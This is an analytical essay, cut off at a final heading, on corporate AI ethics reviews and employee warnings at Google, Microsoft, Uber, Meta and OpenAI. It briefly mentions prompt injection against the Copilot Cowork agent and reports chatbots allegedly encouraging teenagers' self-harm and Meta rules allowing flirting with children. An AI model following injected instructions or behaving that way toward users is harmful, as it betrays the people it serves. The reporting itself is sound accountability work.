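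Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, IBM's committee, a board of about 20 department leaders, rejected a client's request to adapt face recognition to detect fevers and masks. It concluded that manual checks would be good enough and intrude less on privacy. Six months later IBM announced it was discontinuing its face recognition service, so the refusal probably lost it little long-term business.

Reuters learned about these decisions from the companies' own ethics chiefs, who had an interest in describing refusals. Nobody outside the companies could check how many similar products the committees had approved. Jascha Galaski, of the campaign group Civil Liberties Union for Europe, told Reuters that transparent and independent committees might be the best solution, but that he didn't think they were realistic.

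### What Microsoft's figures leave out

Microsoft publishes more numbers about its reviews than most companies do. Its Sensitive Uses team has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, almost a quarter of them (more than 450) between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30% of that year's submissions involved AI agents or similar software that acts with some autonomy, and nearly 30% involved custom systems for particular customers. That year Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features, or about 50 a week.

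These figures count the cases that teams submitted, so they don't show how many products Microsoft stopped. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported in 2023 that Microsoft said it had declined to build and deploy some applications after these reviews, but that statement doesn't show how often this happened.

Even a count of refusals would be hard to interpret. A low number might mean that the committee approves almost anything, or that engineers have learned what it rejects and no longer propose it. More useful measures would be how often executives overrule their reviewers, how often a review substantially changes a product, and how many rejected products return under another name.

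Google is a little more open about results. Its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) reports that the company conducted hundreds of reviews that year, and that most products could launch once their teams had followed the reviewers' suggestions. Reviewers also had to consider the harm of not launching a product, such as one that could help doctors diagnose a disease. This is reasonable, but it gives product teams an argument for release in almost every case.

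Two recent examples show what a Microsoft review can change. Copilot Cowork is an AI agent that sends emails and arranges meetings for a user. The reviewers worried that attackers could hide instructions in material the agent reads. The finished product flags suspected attacks and asks before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. Microsoft released it to a limited group in March 2026 and more widely in June. Copilot Health answers medical questions using people's own health records. Microsoft released it to selected American adults in May 2026, after more than 250 clinicians and members of the public helped test it.

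Both products went on sale. A confirmation step that stops an agent from emailing the wrong file is useful, but a competent team might have added many of the same safeguards without a Sensitive Uses review. Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the team's work as "hands-on counseling", which sounds more like advice than a veto.

### Why Google withheld Meena and LaMDA

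The chatbot that Google held back longest began around 2018 as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, a Google engineer who set out to build a program that could converse more naturally than any before it. Google published a research paper about the chatbot, Meena, in January 2020. Its developers had trained Meena on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. Google said at the time that it wasn't releasing a public demonstration because safety and bias were difficult to deal with.

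Noam Shazeer later joined the project. He had helped invent the Transformer, the type of model that ChatGPT would also use. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications.

Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a March 2023 Wall Street Journal article, describes how the two engineers tried to get the chatbot released. They asked Google to let outside researchers use it, tried to build it into the Google Assistant, and later wanted a public demonstration. Executives refused several times. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, said they had rejected even a limited release on the grounds that it didn't meet the AI Principles on safety and fairness. A Google spokesman said the chatbot had been through many reviews and that the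 company had barred wider releases for various reasons.

Nemade's account and Google's statement from 2020 are good evidence that the company code played a part. The fears were also realistic, since Microsoft had withdrawn a chatbot called Tay in 2016 after users got it to praise Hitler. Google's senior council considered large language models in 2021 and let research continue "cautiously", but ruled that Google should not launch one without a full review. By late 2022 LaMDA had been through eleven reviews. The concerns included fairness, factual accuracy and people's tendency to see human qualities in a machine. That year Google let members of the public try LaMDA, but only through an app with a few experimental demonstrations.

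Current and former employees told the Journal that executives were also cautious because they feared for Google's reputation and for search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. A chatbot that invented facts could make people trust Google's search results less. A chatbot that answered questions well might have been just as unwelcome, since people who already have an answer have less reason to click on an advertisement.

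Disputes among Google's staff made the subject even more sensitive. Timnit Gebru, who had co-written *Gender Shades* before joining Google, left in late 2020 after a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her for refusing to retract it, which Google denied. In 2022 an engineer, Blake Lemoine, published conversations with LaMDA and claimed it was sentient. Lemoine later said Google had considered releasing a version that May but decided against it because of the controversy. Google had fired him by then, so he wasn't a neutral witness.

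Until late 2022, Google had both ethical and commercial reasons to keep its LaMDA chatbot private, so its decisions in those years can't show which mattered more. Even without the AI Principles, executives might have withheld LaMDA to protect the search business.

### The builders found Character.AI

De Freitas and Shazeer left Google in late 2021. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had personally asked them to stay but had not promised to release the chatbot. Shazeer later said they had decided that "we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup". They founded Character.AI that November and released its software in 2022. Users could talk to chatbots that played historical figures, fictional characters or psychologists, or create their own. By March 2023 investors valued the company at more than $1 billion, although it had no revenue.

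These engineers resigned because they objected to Google's caution, whereas engineers who refuse work on ethical grounds usually want their employer to be more cautious. Google could withhold its own model, but its former employees knew how to build another. Engineers who are hard to replace can use that leverage to get a product released as well as to stop one.

*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Google made a $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI in 2024, and that both founders returned to Google with dozens of colleagues. Weeks later Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. She alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide because of long, intimate conversations with the company's chatbots. Other families also sued, alleging that the chatbots had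 shown their children sexual content or encouraged suicide, self-harm or violence.

In late 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 it agreed to settle five of the cases, including Garcia's, so no court decided in those cases whether the chatbots had caused the deaths. The company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). It was also competing with much larger companies, so the lawsuits may not have been the only cause (CNN, in Egypt Independent, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides*, 2026).

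On 2 December the bankrupt Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for its platform and would keep it running. The attorneys general of 42 states had opposed selling users' conversations and said that 2.1 million of the accounts belonged to minors, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). Character.AI has since said that under-18s' accounts and data will not go to the buyer.

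These events partly support Google's caution. Its reviewers had worried that people would treat LaMDA as human, and the lawsuits concerned young people who had formed strong attachments to chatbots. But Character.AI was a different product, with romantic companions and many teenage users. Google might have released something safer, and De Freitas and Shazeer might then have stayed.

I think the refusal still had some value, even though the builders found another way to release their work. More than 500 million people used Google Assistant each month in 2020. An early LaMDA inside it would have reached far more people than Character.AI did, at a time when nobody had much experience of how the public would use such a chatbot.

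### Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December. That month Jen Gennai, who led the team responsible for applying the AI Principles, called her staff together. Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reports that she told them some compromises might be necessary. Google scored products on their readiness in several categories. Gennai said a product still had to reach 100% on child safety, but 80% or 85% might be enough on fairness.

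The pressure increased in February 2023, when Microsoft introduced a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology and Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. A promotional video showed Bard getting a fact about a space telescope wrong, and Alphabet's share price fell sharply (Fortune (2023)).

Google employees who tested Bard were often unimpressed. One called it "a pathological liar". Others reported that its advice on landing a plane would cause a crash and that its answers about scuba diving could kill someone. In February an employee posted a message, viewed by nearly 7,000 people, asking the company not to launch Bard. According to people familiar with the matter, members of Gennai's team wrote in an evaluation submitted in March that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm, and Gennai overruled them. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March and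 called it an experiment.

Gennai replied that the decision had not been hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who then approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and "appropriate disclaimers". Google said responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams that applied the principles. Some employees told Bloomberg that the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

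The two accounts differ over whether Gennai overruled her team or simply referred its evaluation upwards, but in both the reviewers objected and Google launched the product anyway. Bloomberg relied on 18 current and former workers, who may have been unhappier than most, but it also saw internal documents.

Google did not clearly break its own rules, because the AI Principles allowed a risky product if Google believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and the review process gave senior executives the final decision. The reviewers could do little once those executives wanted to launch. According to Bloomberg, the company had told ethics staff not to get in the way of generative AI products or try to kill them.

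### What competition changed

The wording of the AI Principles was the same in March 2023 as when Google held back Meena in 2020, but Google now had more to lose by following them. In 2020 it could keep a chatbot private without losing users to a rival, and a public failure would have damaged its reputation. By 2023 ChatGPT had attracted a huge audience, and Google's leaders feared losing the search business if they waited. Executives who had cited safety and fairness as a reason for delay now accepted a lower score on fairness.

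Competition doesn't fully explain Bard's release, because the chatbot had also improved. Google said that LaMDA had become safer and more accurate, and eleven reviews had presumably led to some fixes. OpenAI and Microsoft had also made the public more familiar with chatbots' mistakes, so an error by Bard was less shocking than one by Meena would have been. But Google's own reviewers thought Bard wasn't ready, and improvement alone is unlikely to have made it ready less than four months after ChatGPT appeared.

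A defender of the launch could add that withholding Bard would no longer have protected anybody, since people could get bad diving advice from ChatGPT instead. This argument is stronger than it was in 2020, when the public had no comparable chatbot. However, it would justify almost any release that follows a competitor's, and the competitor can use the same argument. Google also had a far larger audience than most companies and could bring a chatbot to people who weren't looking for one.

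In 2022 Google also decided not to release its image generator, Imagen, partly because its pictures favoured lighter skin and matched professions to gender stereotypes. Reviewers had at first prevented even Google's own testers from generating pictures of people. The testers complained, especially because other companies' models allowed it, and researchers relaxed the rule to permit people without photorealistic faces. OpenAI and Stability AI opened their image generators to the public that summer and autumn, and in 2023 Google began offering Imagen to cloud customers.

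Google still cancelled some products during the race. In 2023 it abandoned an app of chatbot characters for young people, similar in concept to Character.AI, which Fortune (2023) called Bubble Characters. Fortune could not establish whether concern about children had influenced the decision, and the app may simply have been a poor product. The case therefore shows only that competition didn't force Google to launch everything.

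A company code seems much better at keeping a company out of a new business than at making it accept losses in its main one. Google's committee refused the lending project even though other companies were already selling AI credit scoring in 2020. But Google was new to that market and could stay out without losing any existing business, while ChatGPT threatened the business that paid for almost everything else at the company.

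### The committees since Bard

Google's central review team lost much of its independence. In 2022 Google moved the team into its compliance office and described the move as a sign of maturity. In January 2024 Wired reported that Google was splitting the team up and that Gennai no longer led it. A year later Google removed the list of applications it had promised not to pursue, so reviewers had fewer firm rules to cite. Google's February 2026 progress report describes several layers of oversight, with automated tests and expert reviews, according to Digital Watch's *Google outlines progress in responsible AI development*. The reviews can still have an effect, since one preceded Google's withdrawal from the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest that month.

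Microsoft also made cuts during the rush to release chatbots. Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the company's principles. The Office of Responsible AI survived and its caseload has grown, so Microsoft now asks employees a short set of factual questions about each generative AI product, and software assigns the requirements the product must meet. This probably catches more routine problems than a voluntary system would, but few products can get anything like the two years of debate that the voice software received.

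Microsoft has also revised its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI, and adopted a Sensitive Interactions Policy for chatbots that hold open-ended conversations and remember their users. The policy requires teams to keep these chatbots from behaving as if they were human and to help users avoid "emotional entanglement", with extra protection for young people. Google's reviewers had raised a similar concern about LaMDA by 2022. Microsoft adopted the policy after families had sued Character.AI and several American states had begun to regulate companion chatbots, so fear of liability may have influenced it as much as the company's principles did.

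## Insiders' warnings about products already in use: Uber, Microsoft and Meta

Google's and Microsoft's review committees do most of their work before a product launches. After launch, the employees who test the product, operate it or see how customers use it are often the first to notice a danger. Insiders at Uber, Microsoft and Meta raised such concerns through emails, letters to regulators, leaks and protests. The dates show how long each company took to respond and what prompted the response.

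### Five days at Uber

On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, a testing operations manager in Uber's self-driving car unit, emailed the unit's head, other executives and company lawyers. The email was 890 words long, according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018). Miller wrote that the test cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", and that this had happened nearly every other day in February. He mostly blamed the operators, who sat behind the wheel to take over when the software failed. He wrote that several seemed not to have been properly vetted or trained, and that Uber rarely dismissed those who kept driving badly. According to Smart Cities Dive, Miller also listed incidents that Uber had been slow to investigate, including one in which a car drove on the sidewalk.

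He proposed putting a second operator back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). Uber had gone from two operators to one in late 2017. With two, one person could watch the road while the other recorded what the software was doing. A lone operator had to do both, and nobody else in the car would notice if they stopped paying attention.

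Five days after the email, an Uber car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she crossed a road with her bicycle at night in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was the only operator in the car. Police reports showed that her phone had been streaming Hulu, according to Gizmodo Australia.

There is no public evidence that Uber changed anything in those five days. Hiring and training more operators would have taken longer, but the company could have paired its existing operators and parked about half the cars. It acted much faster after the crash, when it stopped all its tests on public roads.

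It is less certain that a second operator would have saved Herzberg. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept reclassifying her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The published parts of Miller's email don't mention this defect. Still, even without spotting Herzberg in the dark, a second operator might have prevented the crash by noticing that Vasquez was looking at her phone. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, with Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor, and found that the move to a single operator had removed a safeguard.

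Uber resumed self-driving tests on public roads in Pittsburgh in December 2018, nine months after the crash, with two operators in every car. Uber had done what Miller asked, but the crash explains the change far better than his email does. Publicity about the email can't explain it either, because Uber had already announced its plans for a second operator when The Information, a technology news site, published the email on 10 December. At most, the email may have given executives the idea before the crash.

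Miller had disclosed a danger to the appropriate people, as engineers should under the *Software Engineering Code*. He left Uber the same month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). Uber sold the self-driving unit to another developer, Aurora, less than three years after the crash.

### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, had more time than Miller to raise his concerns and tried more ways of doing so. In late 2023 he was testing Copilot Designer, which used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model to generate pictures from a written description, or prompt. Jones found that it often added violent or sexual content that nobody had asked for. The prompt "car accident", for example, sometimes produced a sexualised picture of a woman, he wrote in his letter to the Federal Trade Commission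 (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. ABC 17 News' *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials* quotes the letter.

OpenAI already knew about part of this. According to Quartz, it reported in October 2023 that DALL-E 3 sometimes produced "suggestive or borderline racy content" without being asked. ChatGPT used the same model, but Jones told the Associated Press that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the problems he had found in Copilot Designer. If he was right, Microsoft could have fixed much of the problem without waiting for a better model.

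Jones reported the images inside Microsoft in December 2023, and the company told him to take his findings to OpenAI. He did, and also posted a letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn. Fortune (2024) reports that a manager then told him Microsoft's lawyers wanted the post deleted, and he reluctantly deleted it. He later contacted a US Senate committee and the attorney general of Washington state, where Microsoft has its headquarters.

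He repeatedly asked Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer until it was safer. When it refused, he asked it to add warnings and an adult age rating, since the Android app was rated "E for Everyone". On 6 March 2024 he wrote to the FTC and to Microsoft's board. Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter* reports that he asked the board for an independent review of how the company handled reports of AI incidents.

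CNBC published his account that day, along with similar images its own reporters had made. The images included demons about to eat an infant, and Darth Vader beside mutilated children. Two days later, CNBC found that Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts in its story, including "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. The tool now also refused to draw children playing assassins with assault rifles.

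Many other problematic images still got through the filters. The prompt "car accident" still produced images of pools of blood and distorted faces, and "automobile accident" still produced images of women in revealing clothes sitting on wrecked cars. The tool also still drew Disney characters in war zones. Microsoft told CNBC that it was continuously monitoring the system and adding controls to strengthen its filters. It had earlier said that it had robust internal channels for employees' concerns and that it encouraged people to use them.

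Jones had used those channels for three months. Microsoft may have been working on the filters during that time, and it had already tightened them in January, after the news site 404 Media linked its image generator to fake sexual pictures of Taylor Swift. But it blocked prompts from CNBC's story within two days of publication, which is good evidence that the press coverage had an effect. The blocks also suggest that Microsoft was fixing the reported examples rather than the underlying fault, because a filter that blocks "pro choice" doesn't stop the model from adding sexual images to a picture of a car crash.

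### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

At Meta, the danger was in the company's own rules. An internal document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", set out for employees and contractors what the company's chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were allowed to say. Reuters obtained a copy and reported on it on 14 August 2025. The document allowed chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations. According to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, a chatbot could flirt with a child but could not describe sexual actions to the child during roleplay. The document also allowed chatbots to give false medical information and to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

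The document described the limits of what was allowed, and Gizmodo quotes its explanation that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". It is reasonable for a content policy to allow mediocre answers, since a chatbot will often give them, but that doesn't explain why the rules allowed flirting with children. According to a Reuters report carried by Global News, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

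Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and called the passages on children an error. It removed them after Reuters asked about them in early August, before the story appeared. In a letter to Meta, Senator Markey's office pointed out that the company had revised the rules only after the press obtained them. Meta told Reuters that it had not revised some other passages the reporters had asked about.

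Meta had received earlier warnings. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that employees in several departments had worried about the chatbots engaging in sexual roleplay with minors, and that the newspaper's own tests had produced such conversations. Meta called the tests contrived but restricted what accounts registered to minors could do. Common Dreams reports that ParentsTogether Action, a children's advocacy group, also warned about the chatbots that month. Internal documents that later emerged in a lawsuit by New Mexico showed that safety staff had objected in early 2024 to romantic chatbots for minors. Meta accused the state of choosing its evidence selectively.

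Two weeks after the Reuters story, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and to stop discussing suicide, self-harm and eating disorders with them. It also limited which AI characters, or chatbots with invented personalities, teenagers could talk to. In October it promised to let parents turn off teenagers' private chats with these characters. In January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide until a new version was ready, though they could still use Meta's general assistant.

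Reuters deserves most of the credit for the removal of the passages, because Meta deleted them within days of the reporters' questions. The later limits had more causes. Senators and state attorneys general had begun to investigate, parents had sued OpenAI and Character.AI over their children's deaths, and the suspension came shortly before the New Mexico case went to trial. Nobody has publicly identified the person who gave Reuters the document. If it was an employee, as seems likely, the leak achieved more than the safety staff's objections had.

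Meta's decision mattered because its chatbots were built into apps that a great many teenagers already used, although teenagers could find romantic chatbots elsewhere. Character.AI, for example, still allowed open-ended conversations with under-18s when the Reuters story appeared.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rents out storage, computing power and AI tools such as translation. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of Azure had soared after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. According to the agency's summary in SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*, the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, then checked them against its own AI systems for choosing targets.

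Some employees had been protesting for months by then. Hossam Nasr, a software engineer who worked on Azure, had helped start No Azure for Apartheid, a group that wanted Microsoft to stop working with the Israeli military. In October 2024 he and a colleague organised a lunchtime vigil at the company's headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza. Microsoft fired them both by phone that evening, according to *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza* (O'Brien, 2024).

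Microsoft's first review ended in May 2025. Microsoft (2025) said it had acted on concerns from employees and the public about the media reports. After interviewing dozens of employees and reading documents, it reported finding no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms of service. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

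On 6 August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call published a much more specific account, based on interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on internal Microsoft documents that the Guardian had obtained. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the US National Security Agency, kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in a separate area of Azure. The unit's own servers had room only for the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. By July 2025 Microsoft's data centres in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though some of it may have belonged to other units.

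Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit's archive had helped plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said it had also saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks. Microsoft said it had not known its products were being used to surveil civilians.

Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for one unit of the defence ministry. His message, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, says the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft kept its other work for the Israeli military.

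### Reporting and protest

Davies and Abraham (2025) wrote in *Israel/OPT* that Microsoft's decision resulted directly from their investigation. They were judging the impact of their own work, but the evidence supports them. Smith thanked the Guardian in his message to staff and did not mention the protests. Microsoft had a motive to credit a newspaper over employees it had fired, so his thanks alone prove little. The dates are stronger evidence. More than a year of protest and several months of general press reports had led only to a review that cleared the company, whereas a detailed article led to a new review within nine days and a withdrawal within 50 days.

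Microsoft's withdrawal of services also matches the article more closely than it matches the employees' demands. The employees wanted the company to end all its work with the Israeli military, but it ended the services to the unit that the reporters had described.

The largest protests came too late to explain the second review. Current and former employees and other activists set up a camp at the headquarters a few days after Microsoft announced the review, and a group later occupied Smith's office. Microsoft fired four employees that week, two of them for taking part in the sit-in, according to The Times of Israel's *Microsoft fires 4 workers for on-site protests over company's ties to Israel*. These protests may have made executives keener to act in September. Nasr told KIRO 7 that the withdrawal was "validation that direct action works" (*One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft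 still needs to cut ties*, 2026).

Protest probably contributed in less visible ways. By Microsoft's account, employees' concerns helped prompt the first review, and because that review found nothing, the Guardian's evidence was more embarrassing. Insiders also supplied some of that evidence. No public evidence shows that the Microsoft sources belonged to No Azure for Apartheid, but a year of argument about the contract may have encouraged people to talk. Without the leaked documents, reporters would have had only the word of anonymous sources against that of a company that had just investigated itself.

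Smith explained the first review's failure by saying that the Guardian's sources knew things Microsoft could not find out without looking at a customer's data. This is only partly convincing, because the second review used Microsoft's own financial records, internal documents and messages, not the customer's data, and all of that material existed when the first review took place. According to +972 Magazine, Microsoft engineers had worked with Unit 8200 daily in early 2022, and an intelligence source thought it was "pretty clear" to executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary what the audio files were. The first reviewers may not have known which of hundreds of accounts to examine. But some people inside the company probably did know, and what they knew either did not reach the reviewers or did not persuade them.

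### Where the recordings went

Microsoft's decision does not seem to have ended the surveillance. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, weeks before Microsoft cut off the services. Davies and Abraham's intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's questions, so the final destination is unconfirmed. Berger (2025) recounts in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* that Israeli officials told reporters the unit had backed up the data and its operations had suffered no damage. Officials would probably say this whether or not it was true, but the unit had plenty of time to back up the data in the seven weeks between the article and the withdrawal.

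Microsoft also declined to tell the Associated Press how it would stop the military from moving the work to one of its other Azure accounts. The company had given up some revenue, since its 2023 documents predicted hundreds of millions of dollars from Unit 8200 over five years, but this was well under 0.1% of Microsoft's sales.

Berger, a legal scholar at Stanford, sees arguments on both sides. Courts and government watchdogs tend to defer to security agencies in wartime, so a company that controls the servers may be the only outsider able to limit a surveillance programme. But Microsoft decided by itself to cut off an intelligence agency that had come to depend on it. If companies do this often, Berger warns, agencies may stop using them for national security work, and companies would lose their influence over how that work is done.

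The withdrawal has apparently lasted. In June 2026 Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reported that Covington had completed its work and that the findings had not changed. Microsoft promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, and clearer rules for employees who hold security clearances. *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) explains that these rules concern clearances issued by foreign governments. An employee with such a clearance may know what a military customer is doing and believe that the law forbids telling head office.

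In November 2025, Microsoft had already opened a channel called Trusted Technology Review, which lets employees anonymously report misuse of its technology. GeekWire noted that this followed months of pressure from inside and outside the company. The protesters are more likely to have caused this change than the withdrawal, because employees had complained that Microsoft wasn't listening to them, while the Guardian's article was about surveillance.

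### Internal warnings and public ones

| Product | Earliest known internal warning | Main press report | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's test cars | 13 March 2018 | 10 December 2018 | Stopped road tests after the death on 18 March 2018 |
| Copilot Designer | December 2023 | 6 March 2024 | Blocked some prompts by 8 March 2024 |
| Meta's chatbots | Early 2024 | 14 August 2025 | Removed passages on children in August 2025, after reporters' questions |
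| Azure for Unit 8200 | 2024, in staff protests | 6 August 2025 | Disabled some services on 25 September 2025 |

In each of the last three cases, after months or years of internal objections, the company acted within weeks, sometimes days, of hearing from reporters. Microsoft had known about Jones's images since December, so CNBC's story mainly increased the pressure to do something about them. The Guardian's article also gave Microsoft new facts, because some of its sources were in Israeli intelligence and would never have used a Microsoft reporting channel.

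Public warnings also had a weakness, because each company mostly corrected what reporters had been able to show. Microsoft blocked prompts that CNBC had printed, and Meta deleted the passages that Reuters had asked about but left others in place. An engineer who understands a system can describe the underlying fault, but reporters need examples, which a company can remove quickly. In his email, Miller identified what he saw as the cause, the use of a single operator, and asked for a remedy that would have covered every car.

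These cases can't show that internal warnings usually fail, because successful warnings rarely leave a public record. If Uber had restored the second operator on 14 March and Herzberg had crossed the road safely, The Information would have had little reason to publish Miller's email. In Widder's interviews, the engineer who reported a possible fault in crane safety simulations got it investigated and corrected. Outsiders know about it only because a researcher asked.

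Suppose a company's employees raise 100 serious concerns in a year and managers fix 90. Of the ten they ignore, two reach the press. The public sees two warnings, both ignored, although the company acted on nine out of ten. A company that fixed only ten of 100 might look the same from outside if its employees were too frightened to talk to reporters.

Employees may well be afraid to speak up. By September 2025, more than a dozen Microsoft employees had lost their jobs or faced arrest after protesting over Gaza, and the law protects some kinds of disclosure much better than others. Microsoft could publish figures to show how well Trusted Technology Review, its internal reporting channel, works. The most useful figures would be how many reports led to a change in a product or contract, and how long the change took.

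## OpenAI's shelved erotic chatbot, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI's plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT drew objections before anyone could use the feature, whereas the products at Uber, Microsoft and Meta were already in use when insiders' warnings became public. OpenAI announced the feature in October 2025, postponed it twice and put it on hold in March 2026. Most of the public evidence about the internal debate comes from anonymous sources who spoke to The Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times.

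### The announcement

In May 2024, OpenAI said in draft rules for its models' behaviour that it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow erotica in "age-appropriate contexts". Joanne Jang, who helped write the rules, said the company wanted to start a conversation about whether to ban erotica in every case (Michigan Public, 2024).

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for users' mental health (quoted by 404 Media). He said OpenAI had since managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would loosen the restrictions, with "erotica for verified adults" planned for December. When critics objected, Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to age ratings for films (Fortune (2025)).

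Altman had not warned his employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Hours before his post, OpenAI had introduced a well-being council of outside experts who study subjects such as mental health and child development. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes their role as advising the company and asking questions, and adds, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." Like Axon's ethics board, the council could object to a product but not block it.

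### Three objections

In January 2026 OpenAI told the council it was going ahead with the feature. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) quotes the Journal's sources as saying the members were "unanimous—and furious". Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* says the council then had eight members, but OpenAI's page on the council names six and doesn't explain the difference.

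The advisers' first objection was that erotic conversations could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. Some employees worried that users might become compulsive, move on to increasingly extreme material, or neglect real relationships. Unlike the erotic novels adults can already read, a chatbot replies, and it can keep a sexual relationship going for as long as the user wants.

One adviser also raised the risk of suicide, pointing to people who had taken their own lives after becoming intensely attached to ChatGPT and warning that OpenAI could be creating a "sexy suicide coach". The fear was that someone in crisis might trust a chatbot they were attached to over the people around them. By March 2026 OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

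The advisers also expected minors to find ways to access the feature. OpenAI could reduce this problem with a better age check, but even a perfect one would not address the other two objections, because adults can also become dependent or suicidal.

OpenAI planned some safeguards, including allowing erotic text but not erotic images, audio or video. A spokeswoman called this "smut rather than pornography", according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"*. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* reports that the company was also training its models to discourage exclusive emotional dependence and intended to study the long-term effects. Nobody has published a test of whether that training worked.

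### What a 12% error rate could mean

OpenAI's age check estimates whether someone is under 18 based on how they use ChatGPT. The Journal reported that the system at one point misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time, and that about 100 million under-age people used ChatGPT each week. If that error rate held across that group, the system would have treated about 12 million minors as adults.

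That is an estimate of how many could have got past the age check, and fewer would have used the feature. If one in ten of the misclassified minors had tried it, 1.2 million would have had erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Adding an identity check to the age estimate would have reduced the number further. Altman had promised erotica only for "verified" adults, and Business Today (2026) reports that users would probably have had to verify that they were over 18. If that check had stopped nine in ten of the minors who tried, about 120,000 would still have got through.

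These figures could be too high or too low. The errors were probably more common among 17-year-olds than 13-year-olds, since older teenagers write more like adults. The system may also have improved after the tests. But the calculation leaves out children who borrow a parent's account.

OpenAI said that its system performed in line with industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. Both statements may be true, but an error rate tolerable for one product can be far too high for another. To limit the number of misclassified minors to 100,000, OpenAI would have needed an error rate of 0.1%.

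OpenAI could lower the rate by treating more of the doubtful cases as minors. It had said in October that it would be cautious when it couldn't confirm someone's age (Fortune (2025)). But for every 100 million adult users, each extra percentage point mistaken for minors would lock out and annoy another million people. That gives OpenAI, which wants to "treat adult users like adults", a reason not to be too strict.

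### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

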